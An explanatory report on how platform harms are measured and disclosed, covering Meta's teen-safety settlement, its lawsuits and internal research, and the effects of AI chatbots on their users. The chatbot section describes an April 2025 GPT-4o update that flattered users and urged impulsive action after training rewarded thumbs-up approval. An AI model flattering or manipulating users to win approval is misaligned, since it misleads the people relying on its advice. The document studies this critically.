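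Many of the terms Meta must meet concern product features, such as cutting teenagers off after two hours a day, locking them out overnight and hiding like counts by default. An auditor can verify these changes by checking the app. But the results of Project Daisy suggest that Meta could comply fully with the term on like counts and still have little effect on teenagers' mood.

Other terms of the judgment deal with harm more directly, requiring Meta to evaluate regularly how often teenagers are exposed to harmful experiences. Meta's announcement, *Meta's Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General*, describes this as continuing existing work, but the company is now legally required to do it and has an auditor to check it.

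Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices choose the auditor together, and Meta pays. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the auditor will have access to the staff, systems, raw data and internal communications needed for the evaluation. The judgment also allows the auditor to examine how Meta defines and measures harmful experiences, and to approve metrics.

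An auditor's power to approve metrics could matter more than its access to data. In 2021, bullying on Instagram looked far rarer in Meta's count of rule-breaking views than in its own survey of users. If Meta reported only the count, an auditor could verify every calculation and still leave the public with a poor idea of what teenagers experience. An auditor who can approve metrics could press for regular surveys, with the same questions each time, alongside the counts.

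Even good figures on exposure would not establish how it affects teenagers or whether the new protections reduce it. Meta has six months to make the product changes. If it introduced them in stages to randomly chosen groups of teenagers, the auditor could compare those who had the protections with those who did not yet have them.

The auditor can report concerns directly to the states' committee. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any "material weakness" the auditor identifies, but other recommendations are not binding. *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* (Swift, 2026) reports that whistleblowers and others consider the auditor a key but imperfect part of the settlement. It also reports that New Mexico could not obtain similar compliance terms in its court order against Meta earlier that month.

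The auditor's full reports are confidential, and the public will see only a summary. The audit also does not cover Meta's public claims about safety. If the company announced that bullying of teenagers had halved, the judgment would not require the auditor to check the claim, even if the confidential data contradicted it. This is a significant gap, because a technically correct figure, such as the proactive rate, can be very misleading.

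### Payment, benchmarks and secrecy

Critics' first objection to these audits is often that an auditor that depends on a platform's fees may hesitate to offend it. For example, when X switched from FTI to BDO, other firms could see that a critical auditor had lost a client.

Payment cannot fully explain why auditors give lenient opinions on risk. Platforms pay for the audits of all their duties, yet in 2025 auditors gave 43% of services a negative opinion on notifying people of decisions, compared with 5% on assessing systemic risks. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) also reports that FTI rated its client Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, after the site again refused to verify the age of all its visitors.

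Part of the difference may be that platforms are worse at sending notifications than at assessing risks, but the duty to notify is also far more precise. An auditor can see whether a message was late or left out the user's options for appeal, but neither the law nor professional practice has settled how much risk to teenagers' mental health is too much. Without a benchmark, auditors have to rely on the company's own standards or make a judgement the company can dispute. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises auditors for their apparent reluctance to interpret the law, although it values the reports for disclosing the benchmarks platforms had set for themselves.

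Regulators have begun to fill this gap for children. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, and Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their own practices with them. This gives auditors a firmer standard to test against. Checking practices still won't show whether children are safer, so regulators would also need to specify outcomes, such as the share of 13- to 15-year-olds who received an unwanted sexual advance in the past week. An auditor could then check the survey's wording, sample and calculations, and compare the result with the previous year's. Regulators could set such a measure without agreeing on an acceptable level, because a rise would be informative in itself.

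Secrecy is a more serious problem for the US audit than for the European ones. EU platforms have to publish their audit reports, though Albert found the descriptions of methods and evidence too vague to follow easily. The Commission has been less open about the assessments it holds. It refused to release one platform's risk assessment, and the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, took the preliminary view that the Commission was wrong to presume such reports should stay secret. The Commission maintained its position, partly because it said it needed to protect the purpose of the audit.

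Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, welcomes independent verification of Meta's statements but warns that confidentiality will prevent parents from judging for themselves whether its apps are safe enough. Matthew Lawrence, a law professor at Emory University, was harsher in *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026), a discussion held the day after the announcement. Lawrence said the agreement had "no real disclosure of harm" and risked letting the industry steer its own regulation. Lawrence also saw no monitoring of internal data, but stressed that this was a reaction after only an hour. The auditor's right to raw data resolves the concern about monitoring, but not the one about disclosure.

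Arturo Béjar, who testified at the trial, thinks verification is not enough. He told Bansal and Hendrix that the level of harm "must be independently measured", and that the measure should capture what young people experience. The judgment only partly meets that demand, because Meta remains responsible for the measurement even if the auditor can examine and approve its methods. An auditor that commissioned its own survey of teenagers would be more independent, though it would still need Meta's records to learn what those teenagers had seen.

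The best argument for audits is that auditors can see what outsiders can't. In 2024 a Commission official said that auditors had "diligently" examined the inner workings of the major platforms (Bertuzzi, 2024, *Facebook, TikTok, YouTube were diligently audited under EU digital rulebook, official says*). An auditor can ask engineers how they extracted a dataset, and so might have noticed that the data Facebook gave Social Science One left out half its US users. An auditor with access to internal communications could also have asked Meta why it stopped its Project Mercury study, whereas academics with a legal right to data may never learn that such a study exists.

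Access of this kind justifies some confidentiality. Staff may speak more freely to an auditor who will not publish their names, and a detailed account of how a platform detects predators could help predators avoid detection. Neither reason applies to an overall figure for how many teenagers encountered a given harm each month, or to a description of how Meta arrived at it. The public summary could include both without exposing any user or safeguard.

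## How internal findings became public and how long it took

The auditor of Meta's settlement will report mostly in confidence, so the public may continue to learn about the company's research through leaks, witnesses and lawsuits. These have usually revealed findings years after Meta's staff wrote them up.

### Four dates for each harm

Staff may find a harm long before outsiders hear of it. The company may then change the product without admitting anything, or admit a problem and leave the product alone. The table therefore lists four dates separately, with the time since the internal finding in brackets. The *acknowledgement lag* is the time between a company's first internal finding of a harm and its public acceptance of that finding.

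| Case | Internal finding | Public disclosure | Company's public acceptance | First related product change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 ranking change and negative posts | November 2018 | September 2021 (2 years 10 months) | Never in full (8 years so far) | Spring 2020 (about 1½ years) |
| Instagram and teenage girls' body image | 2019 | September 2021 (about 2 years) | Never as a harm caused by Instagram (about 7 years so far) | May 2021 (about 2 years) |
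| Survey of bad experiences | July 2021 | November 2023 (2 years 4 months) | Never (over 5 years so far) | September 2024 (3 years 2 months) |
| Project Mercury | 2020 | November 2025 (about 5 years) | Never (about 6 years so far) | None known |

The starting dates are debatable. In November 2018 a Facebook researcher found only a correlation between negative comments and extra clicks. Counting instead from April 2019, when colleagues reported the political parties' complaints, shortens the lag before disclosure from 34 months to 29.

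Meta has not fully accepted any of the four findings. It came closest on ranking, when Lars Backstrom conceded that engagement metrics were poorly suited to political content. On body image, the company published its slides and agreed that some girls said Instagram made them feel worse, but denied that this showed Instagram was the cause. It also disputed the survey's wording and dismissed Mercury as a flawed pilot.

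In the first two cases Facebook changed the product before the leak, so publicity was not always necessary. But the changes were modest. Facebook weakened a ranking term for political and health posts and added an option to hide like counts. After the leak, Instagram added "Take a Break", a reminder to stop scrolling. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, later testified that the feature had helped less than hoped, and Stanciuc (2026) reports that 1.8% of teenagers used it. The change listed for the survey is Teen Accounts, which brought automatic protections for teenagers. By 2024 Meta also faced lawsuits from dozens of states, so the survey may have had little to do with that change.

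A long delay doesn't prove concealment. The academics who studied the 2020 election were free to publish, yet their results on mood appeared four and a half years after the vote, almost as long as Mercury took to become public. But the academics always intended to publish, whereas Meta had stopped Mercury.

### Leaks

Frances Haugen copied thousands of pages before she left Facebook in May 2021 and gave them to the *Wall Street Journal*, Congress and the US financial regulator. The *Journal* began publishing in September. The body image research came out sooner than Mercury partly because it was leaked, so no judge had to approve its release.

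A leaker can copy only the files she can access at work, and she chooses which to take. Many of Haugen's documents were posts and presentations from the company's internal network, so they record researchers' internal arguments better than executives' private decisions. Readers may also get a slide without the data behind it. For example, the claim about "one in three teen girls" was famous before anyone outside the company knew how few girls had answered the question.

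More recent leaks concern research that staff say they could not do or keep. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes documents that four Meta employees gave to Congress about children using virtual reality headsets. The employees alleged that the company had deleted evidence of harm and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data about children. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

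The paper argues that such leaks probably represent a much larger volume of suppressed research. That is plausible, but leaks can't show how much larger. People rarely risk their careers to release a study that found no harm, so outsiders can't work out what share of the company's research found harm.

### Testimony

A witness can explain what a document meant and what happened after it was written. Arturo Béjar did this for the survey of bad experiences when he testified before the Senate in November 2023 and at the states' trial in August 2026. At the trial, he said that Meta had consistently put profit before safety and had judged its products by how often and how long people used them (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

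Witnesses simplify, though, and often favour one side. Myle reports in *Zuckerberg Knew. A Whistleblower Has the Emails to Prove It* that Béjar testified that internal rates of harm to teenagers were 400 times what the company told the public. If that ratio was calculated from the survey and Meta's prevalence figures, it compares a share of people with a share of views, and both numbers could be accurate.

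Loupia (2026) reports in *Instagram aurait caché à son patron des données sur la sécurité* that a Meta lawyer ordered the removal of some statistics on teenagers' safety from an internal presentation in 2023, and that Mosseri, the head of Instagram, denied giving any instruction to limit his own access to such statistics. Both could be true if the lawyer acted without asking him, in which case Mosseri may have known less about Instagram's harms than the researchers who worked for him.

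### Court discovery

Each side in a US lawsuit must give the other its relevant documents, including embarrassing ones, in a process called *discovery*. Lawyers can demand executives' emails, which few leakers see. Discovery produced the evidence on Mercury, as well as Mark Zuckerberg's 2021 correspondence about whether to keep doing such research.

Plaintiffs then choose which passages to quote, and Meta regularly objects that they are taken out of context, which is hard to assess when the quotations are short. When the states' trial opened, the court heard that one document described young users as "the best ones" and another called teenagers "hooked", according to The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026). The first phrase could be a cynical remark about addiction or a routine one about which customers stay longest. Meta could remedy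 this for many of the passages it complains about by publishing the whole documents.

Courts also keep much of the material sealed, and companies can withhold confidential legal advice. A settlement may then prevent any further disclosure. Zuckerberg was expected to testify at the states' trial but did not, because Meta settled in the trial's second week. According to ComplexDiscovery, the court also cancelled a September deadline for filing exhibits.

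Legal discovery reveals more about some harms than others because it requires someone who can sue. A teenager with an eating disorder can claim damages, but people can't easily claim them for living in a more polarised country. What discovery covers also depends on earlier leaks. The states began investigating Instagram after the *Journal*'s reports, sued in 2023 and reached trial nearly five years after the leak. The public therefore has many more internal documents about teenagers than about politics after 2021, but this is not evidence that Meta stopped finding political harms.

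### The trials and settlements of 2026

| Date | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | New Mexico against Meta, on child safety | Jury orders Meta to pay $375 million |
| 25 March | A young woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Jury finds both companies negligent and awards $6 million |
| 26 August | States against Meta, Oakland | Settlement of up to $17.1 billion |
| 21 October | New Mexico against Meta, on Facebook users' privacy | Judge orders Meta to pay $25 billion after a jury verdict in September |
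| October–November | Two teenagers against Meta and Snap, Los Angeles | Both companies settle before a jury hears the case |

Meta is contesting the verdicts. The Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the $6 million award, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). In New Mexico's child safety case, a judge added $567 million in August.

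The states had accused Meta of deceiving the public about risks, using features that induce compulsive use in minors, and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General Over Alleged Harms*). The settlement resolved all three claims without an admission of liability. Fortune (2026) reports that the attorneys general call it the largest state consumer-protection settlement outside the tobacco cases of the 1990s.

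Meta puts the figure at about $18 billion, which apparently includes a large award for Texas, according to India Currents. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) says about 30% of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and making matching payments. Even the full $17.1 billion, spread over ten years, averages $1.7 billion a year, or 0.85% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

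New Mexico's $25 billion penalty against Meta is larger but mostly concerns a different harm. The case arose from the Cambridge Analytica affair, and the jury found almost 44 million violations of consumer law. The maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation would have totalled nearly $219.5 billion, but the judge reduced it to about $570 per violation, according to Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*. Reports conflict on whether the verdict covered harmful content as well as privacy. Schuettler (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, writes that jurors rejected the claim that Facebook had lied about removing such content, but Hendricks and Reuters both include Facebook's handling of hate speech among the deceptions. Meta says it will appeal.

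Most individual cases end before a verdict. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the next two teenagers chosen for trial after March either settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district chosen settled with every company. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap's settlements then ended the second Los Angeles trial during jury selection. Thousands of lawsuits remain. Because companies can settle cases they expect to lose and plaintiffs can drop weak ones, the verdicts can't be used to estimate how often platforms harm people.

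### What a verdict establishes about causation

In a California negligence case, the plaintiff must persuade at least nine of twelve jurors that the company's negligence was, more likely than not, a substantial factor in causing the harm, though not necessarily the only one. The Los Angeles verdict therefore means that, on the evidence presented, jurors thought the platforms' negligence had contributed substantially to one woman's problems. It does not measure the effect on anyone else.

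Population studies can't easily settle such a case either. Suppose a product multiplies the risk of an illness by R. The share of ill users who would have stayed well without it is

(R − 1) ÷ R

provided that the product never prevents the illness or merely hastens it. This share exceeds one half only if R is greater than 2. In the earlier example based on Facebook's arrival at US colleges, the share of students with depression rose from 10% to 11.6%, so R is 1.16 and the formula gives about 14%. If jurors knew only that a depressed student had used Facebook, they should conclude that it probably wasn't the cause. They would need evidence about that student, such as when the symptoms began, how much she used the platform and what else was happening in her life.

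A verdict for one plaintiff is also compatible with an average effect too small for most experiments to detect, because serious harm to a few users barely changes the average. The company could then be right that large studies had found no effect, even though the product had made the plaintiff ill.

Consumer-protection cases may not require proof of harm. Meta lost the privacy case despite arguing that New Mexico had not shown that any resident saw, relied on or suffered from the company's statements. The judge found that Facebook had kept making promises after its own employees warned that it couldn't keep them. Internal research can support a finding of dishonesty like this one even when the research is too weak to establish causation.

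Critics also dispute whether the Los Angeles verdict is about the product's design or its content. Section 230, a US law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiff's lawyers attacked design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), asks readers to imagine an Instagram with the same features but only videos of drying paint. He argues that nobody would become addicted to it, so the harm comes from the content, and that the verdicts threaten every site that arranges users' posts.

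The example shows that design does no harm without content people want to watch, but design could still matter when that content is there. A slot machine that never paid out would addict nobody, yet casinos still choose how fast the reels spin. To measure a feature's contribution, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the available posts the same. The company's A/B tests could do that, but a jury's verdict on the whole product can't. Masnick's legal worry is stronger than his causal argument, because a small forum couldn't afford to defend its sorting method in court.

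### Why findings stayed inside

The simplest explanation is that the companies control publication. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues note that researchers in technology companies generally sign strict non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. The companies can therefore choose to release favourable results. Meta has published research suggesting that Facebook helps people grieve, live longer and vote. These findings may all be correct and still give a misleading picture of Facebook's overall effects.

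The same paper accuses Meta of applying a double standard. Meta's researchers accepted a lenient significance threshold (p < 0.1) in a study of benefits to well-being, while the joint studies of the 2020 election used a strict one. The effect of leaving Facebook on votes for Donald Trump narrowly missed that strict threshold. The difference in thresholds is weak evidence of manipulation, because academics had the final say on the election papers and a strict threshold is sensible when testing many outcomes. It is a better argument for testing claimed benefits just as strictly.

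Legal advice can delay or prevent findings. In documents released in October 2026, Meta researchers complained that lawyers were trying to "block or redesign" a study planned with the University of Chicago on young people's social and emotional lives. O'Connor (2026), in *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?*, quotes researchers asking whether lawyers would approve the study if it "only included questions about social support/positive outcomes". They also asked whether they could follow young people over time if they left out Facebook and Instagram specifically.

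O'Connor, a philosopher of science and co-author of the paper on industry influence, calls this *design bias*: choosing questions so that a study is unlikely to find harm. A survey that asks only about friendship can't detect depression, however honestly researchers analyse it. The excerpts are again a selection. Lawyers can have proper reasons, such as consent and privacy, to object to a study of minors, but those reasons don't explain why positive questions would be more acceptable than negative ones.

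When causation is disputed, a company has a more respectable reason to wait. Fortune (2026) reports that in a deposition shown to the New Mexico jury in March, Zuckerberg was asked about image filters that seemed to promote plastic surgery, and said he had seen no "clear evidence that this was going to be harmful". Most of Meta's known findings were surveys or correlations, and nobody should expect a company to announce every one as a proven harm. But Meta could have run the experiments that would settle the matter, and a company that waits for proof while controlling whether anyone looks for it may wait indefinitely.

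Delaying a change can also be profitable. Project Daisy, the test of hidden like counts, reduced Instagram's revenue by about 1%. At Meta's 2025 revenue, a change that reduced company-wide revenue by 1% would cost $2 billion a year, so postponing it for seven years would save about $14 billion. The yearly figure is more than the average yearly payment under the states' settlement, though the comparison is only illustrative because the settlement also forces product changes and Meta faces other claims. Thousands of plaintiffs could also quote an admission to a jury, which helps explain why the acknowledgements column is empty.

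### The comparison with tobacco

Critics often compare Meta with the cigarette companies. Tobacco industry scientists privately recognised the evidence linking smoking with cancer in the 1950s, but Philip Morris did not publicly accept the scientific consensus until 1999, more than 40 years later. In both industries, lawsuits by US states produced large settlements and exposed internal research.

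Some of the tactics also look similar. Meta aimed to get academics to "disavow" and "turn against" Jonathan Haidt, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. O'Connor adds that staff discussed working with the National Academy of Sciences to "greatly shape" the questions it would explore. Such plans are a reason to ask who paid for a reassuring study, but they don't refute the scientific objections to Haidt's work, which researchers such as Candice Odgers have based on published evidence.

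The comparison with tobacco is weakest on the size of the harm. Smokers are roughly 15 to 30 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer. With a risk ratio of 20, the formula above gives 95% as the share of smokers' lung cancers caused by smoking, compared with 14% for depression in the Facebook example. Cigarette companies denied an effect that almost any competent study could detect, whereas Meta's own surveys gave mixed results. Social media also has benefits that cigarettes lack.

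In another respect, platforms are harder to study than cigarettes were. Doctors could ask patients how much they smoked and wait to see who fell ill, without any help from the manufacturers. Nobody can reliably remember which 2,000 posts they saw last week, and the company has the only full record. A platform can therefore slow outside research more than a cigarette company could, just by closing its data interfaces.

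The 1998 tobacco settlement also required the companies to put their litigation documents online, and historians and health researchers have used millions of pages from the resulting archives. Readers who suspect a quotation is out of context can look up the original. Meta's settlement relies on a confidential audit instead.

### Do lawsuits discourage measurement?

If courts punish a company because its researchers found a harm, the company may employ fewer researchers. Suppose, hypothetically, that a study has a 30% chance of finding serious harm, and that such a finding has a 20% chance of reaching court, where it would add $500 million to the damages. The study adds 0.3 × 0.2 × $500 million = $30 million to the company's expected costs, perhaps many times what the research costs.

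Zuckerberg made a version of this argument in 2021, after the *Journal*'s reports. In an email to senior colleagues, he wrote that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff" and suggested that Meta might do less of this research, according to 9to5Mac. The options under discussion included centralising access to sensitive studies, outsourcing them and disbanding some teams. Particle.news' *Unsealed Emails Show Zuckerberg Considered Scaling Back Meta’s Social-Issue Research* reports that centralising was the favoured option, and that Meta says it remains committed to transparent research.

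This is direct evidence that disclosure made Meta's chief executive reconsider the research, but not that teams were then cut for that reason. Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in 2022. That same year, Elon Musk dismissed most of the Twitter group that had worked on algorithmic harms, a year after Twitter published its study of political amplification. Both companies were also cutting costs, and Twitter had a new owner, so neither case isolates the effect of bad publicity. Meta also continued some research on harm, including the 2023–24 study of teenagers' body dissatisfaction, which Reuters later obtained.

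The restrictions are better documented than the cuts. Lawyers resisted the Chicago study and removed data from a presentation, and employees say lawyers discouraged research on children in virtual reality. O'Connor does not date the exchanges about the Chicago study, so it is unclear whether lawsuits caused the resistance. Still, the exchanges suggest that a company can keep a large research department while steering it away from the most important questions.

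Exempting companies from liability for anything they had studied would remove the deterrent to research, but it would also reward a company for documenting a harm and doing nothing about it. A better rule would distinguish the research from what the company did with it. The New Mexico judge penalised Facebook for promises it made despite its employees' warnings, and a company can avoid that penalty by telling the truth. The states' settlement similarly prohibits Meta from making further deceptive statements about its safety features, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

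If the rules only require honesty, companies are still safest saying nothing. Governments therefore also need to require platforms to measure specified harms at regular intervals. The EU's risk assessments and the settlement's duty to evaluate teenagers' harmful experiences are early versions of this. Negligence law helps a little, because it can hold a company responsible for what it should have known. But unless outsiders can discover the harm, a company that never looked for it is still less likely to face a claim. Meta's planned research foundation could make such discoveries more likely if it is independent.

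A law could shorten the delay by requiring companies to register studies of users' safety before they begin and to publish a summary within, say, a year of finishing or abandoning them. It could also protect employees who report a breach. Drug companies already have to register many clinical trials and report the results. Under such a rule, the results of Meta's abandoned Mercury study would have become public around 2021 instead of 2025, together with the company's objections about participants' expectations. Regulators could reduce penalties for companies that published promptly and acted on what they found. They would need to define a "study" broadly, or companies would use product tests to investigate awkward questions, and they would have to exempt details that could help predators or expose individual users.

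## Measuring the effects of AI chatbots on their users

Companies that run AI chatbots face much the same measurement problem as social media platforms. They can tell at once whether a user likes an answer, but not whether months of conversation have left that user lonelier or less in touch with reality. Outsiders see even less than they do on a social network, because chats are private. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published an unusually detailed account of a harmful change that its own tests missed.

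### The over-agreeable version of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

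OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

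The weights matter here as they do in a feed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user asks about putting their savings into a friend's restaurant, and that

reward = quality + v × approval

An honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.95. If approval counts half as much as quality (v = 0.5), the honest answer has the higher total, 1.20 to 1.08. If the two count equally (v = 1), the flattering answer does, 1.55 to 1.50.

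OpenAI had four kinds of check that could have stopped the launch.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Did not block the launch |
| Hands-on testing by staff experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
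| A/B test with a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them, so OpenAI had no guardrail metric for it. Staff had discussed the risk, and the company's researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI gave more weight to good metrics than to a few testers' unease, which it now calls the wrong decision.

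The A/B test was a particularly weak check because it measured user approval, which training had also rewarded. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings should get more of them in a test, whether by being useful or by flattering people. Testing more users would have measured approval more precisely without showing the reason for it.

OpenAI published its full explanation on 2 May, eight days after the release began, whereas Meta's internal findings took years to come out. OpenAI had less room to delay because anyone using ChatGPT could see the flattery. It admitted only that the model had behaved badly, and did not estimate how many people had been harmed by following the model's advice. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B test results look good.

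### Small shares of a very large number of users

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many users show signs of a mental health crisis or of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The shares in the table come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The numbers of people come from The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* and are based on an assumed 800 million weekly users.

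| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, counting implicit signs and suicidal thoughts | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong in more than one row. If the shares have not changed, every additional 100 million weekly users adds 70,000 people to the first row and 150,000 to each of the others. The most recent count for the EU, from *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), is 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function. Applying the same shares gives about 110,000 and 240,000 people, but this is only a rough guide because monthly search users are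 not the same group as weekly ChatGPT users.

OpenAI wrote the definitions and had outside clinicians review them. Its guidelines on emotional reliance describe an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations. The company's software has to infer this from conversations, and even small error rates can distort the estimates when the behaviour is rare. Suppose that 0.05% of users are attached in this way, and that the software detects 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag about 0.145% of users, nearly three times the true share, and more than two-thirds of those flagged will be false alarms. Software that missed most cases could instead underestimate the share. OpenAI acknowledges the problem but did not publish its error rates with the estimates.

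Even perfect detection would not show how much of this distress ChatGPT causes. Some people who discuss suicide with a chatbot would have been suicidal anyway, and the conversation may help some of them.

OpenAI reported that a GPT-5 update had reduced unsatisfactory responses in these areas by 65–80%. That figure measures whether answers followed OpenAI's guidelines, not how they affected users. Clinicians who compared answers in difficult conversations found 39–52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o, though any two clinicians agreed on how to rate an answer only 71–77% of the time.

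The company's new tests also exposed weaknesses in a model it had already released. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives the August 2025 version of GPT-5 a score of 0.507 out of 1 for emotional reliance and the October version 0.976 (higher is better). OpenAI chose unusually hard cases, so the August score does not mean that the model failed in half of ordinary conversations. OpenAI released the August model more than three months after the GPT-4o episode, but only later made emotional reliance part of its standard safety testing for new models.

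Outsiders can test how ChatGPT answers difficult prompts, but they can't check OpenAI's figures for the share of users in distress, because only OpenAI has the conversations. The company warns that it may change its definitions and methods, so a lower figure next year would not necessarily mean that fewer users were in distress.

### Anthropic's study of Claude conversations

Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, has looked for a different kind of harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated, privacy-preserving methods to search 1.5 million conversations for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will lead someone to a distorted view of reality, to value judgements that are not authentically their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. In severe cases, according to the summary post *Disempowerment patterns in real-world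 AI usage*, the AI's influence is so extensive that it fundamentally compromises the person's judgement.

BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports distorted views of reality in one conversation in 1,300 and distorted actions in one in 6,000, or about 77,000 and 17,000 per 100 million conversations. Rates were substantially higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships.

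These rates are shares of conversations, so they are not comparable with OpenAI's, which are shares of users. One conversation in 1,300 is 0.077%, about half of OpenAI's 0.15% for emotional attachment. But if such conversations occurred at random, someone who has ten conversations a week would have a nearly 0.8% chance of at least one that week. They probably cluster among certain users, which would lower the share of people affected.

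The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows how users develop emotional dependency on Claude* reports that users at first rated these conversations positively. This finding, from another company's data, fits OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o episode. A developer that trained its model on such ratings would risk encouraging the conversations most likely to mislead people.

However, the researchers measured only potential harm. The conversations came from a single week in December 2025, so the researchers couldn't tell whether most of the users later acted on what Claude had told them or came to regret it. As with OpenAI's estimates, nobody outside the company can repeat the analysis without its records. Anthropic could make its figures easier to assess by asking a random sample of users, some weeks later, what they had done and whether they regretted it.

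### The OpenAI and MIT trial

OpenAI also worked with the MIT Media Lab on a randomised trial (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each person received one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and one of three tasks (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice). They measured loneliness, time with other people, compulsive use and emotional dependence, which includes distress at being separated from the chatbot.

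On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialising slightly less. Because everyone used a chatbot, the researchers could not tell whether chatbot use had caused either change, and they suggest that holidays or the season might explain both. The trial can show whether one version of ChatGPT is worse than another, but not whether people would be better off without it.

People who used the voice versions were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, after the researchers adjusted for how long each person used the chatbot. That adjustment is questionable because the version affected how long people used it. Participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. If a more appealing voice keeps people talking, and long conversations make them lonelier, then adjusting for time removes part of the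 harm from the estimate.

The differences in loneliness were also tiny, at 0.03–0.04 points on a four-point scale, or about 0.05 SD. A trial with 327 people per version could not reliably detect effects that small, so the evidence for an advantage of voice is tentative.

People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The analysis accounted for how lonely people were at the start, so it provides stronger evidence than a one-off survey. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and talked more as a result.

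Some results contradicted common assumptions about human-like chatbots. Text conversations contained more emotional content than spoken ones. People who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than people who could choose any topic. A regulator that restricted only human-sounding voices or intimate subjects might therefore miss much of the problem.

The trial was also too small to provide evidence about the people in OpenAI's October estimates. If 0.15% of users are heavily attached to ChatGPT, a random sample of 981 would include one or two of them.

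In a companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) did seek out heavy users. They ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and surveyed 4,076 users. They compared randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, and only a minority in either group considered ChatGPT a friend. The survey may have missed some of the most attached users, because it was voluntary and appeared only on the website, although voice mode had started on phones.

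### Independent trials and surveys

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included a control group that didn't use a chatbot, which the OpenAI trial lacked. For three weeks, some participants talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day while others played word games. The researchers found no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, but chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one week and after two. The chatbot may have encouraged them to see friends, or it may have left them feeling they lacked company.

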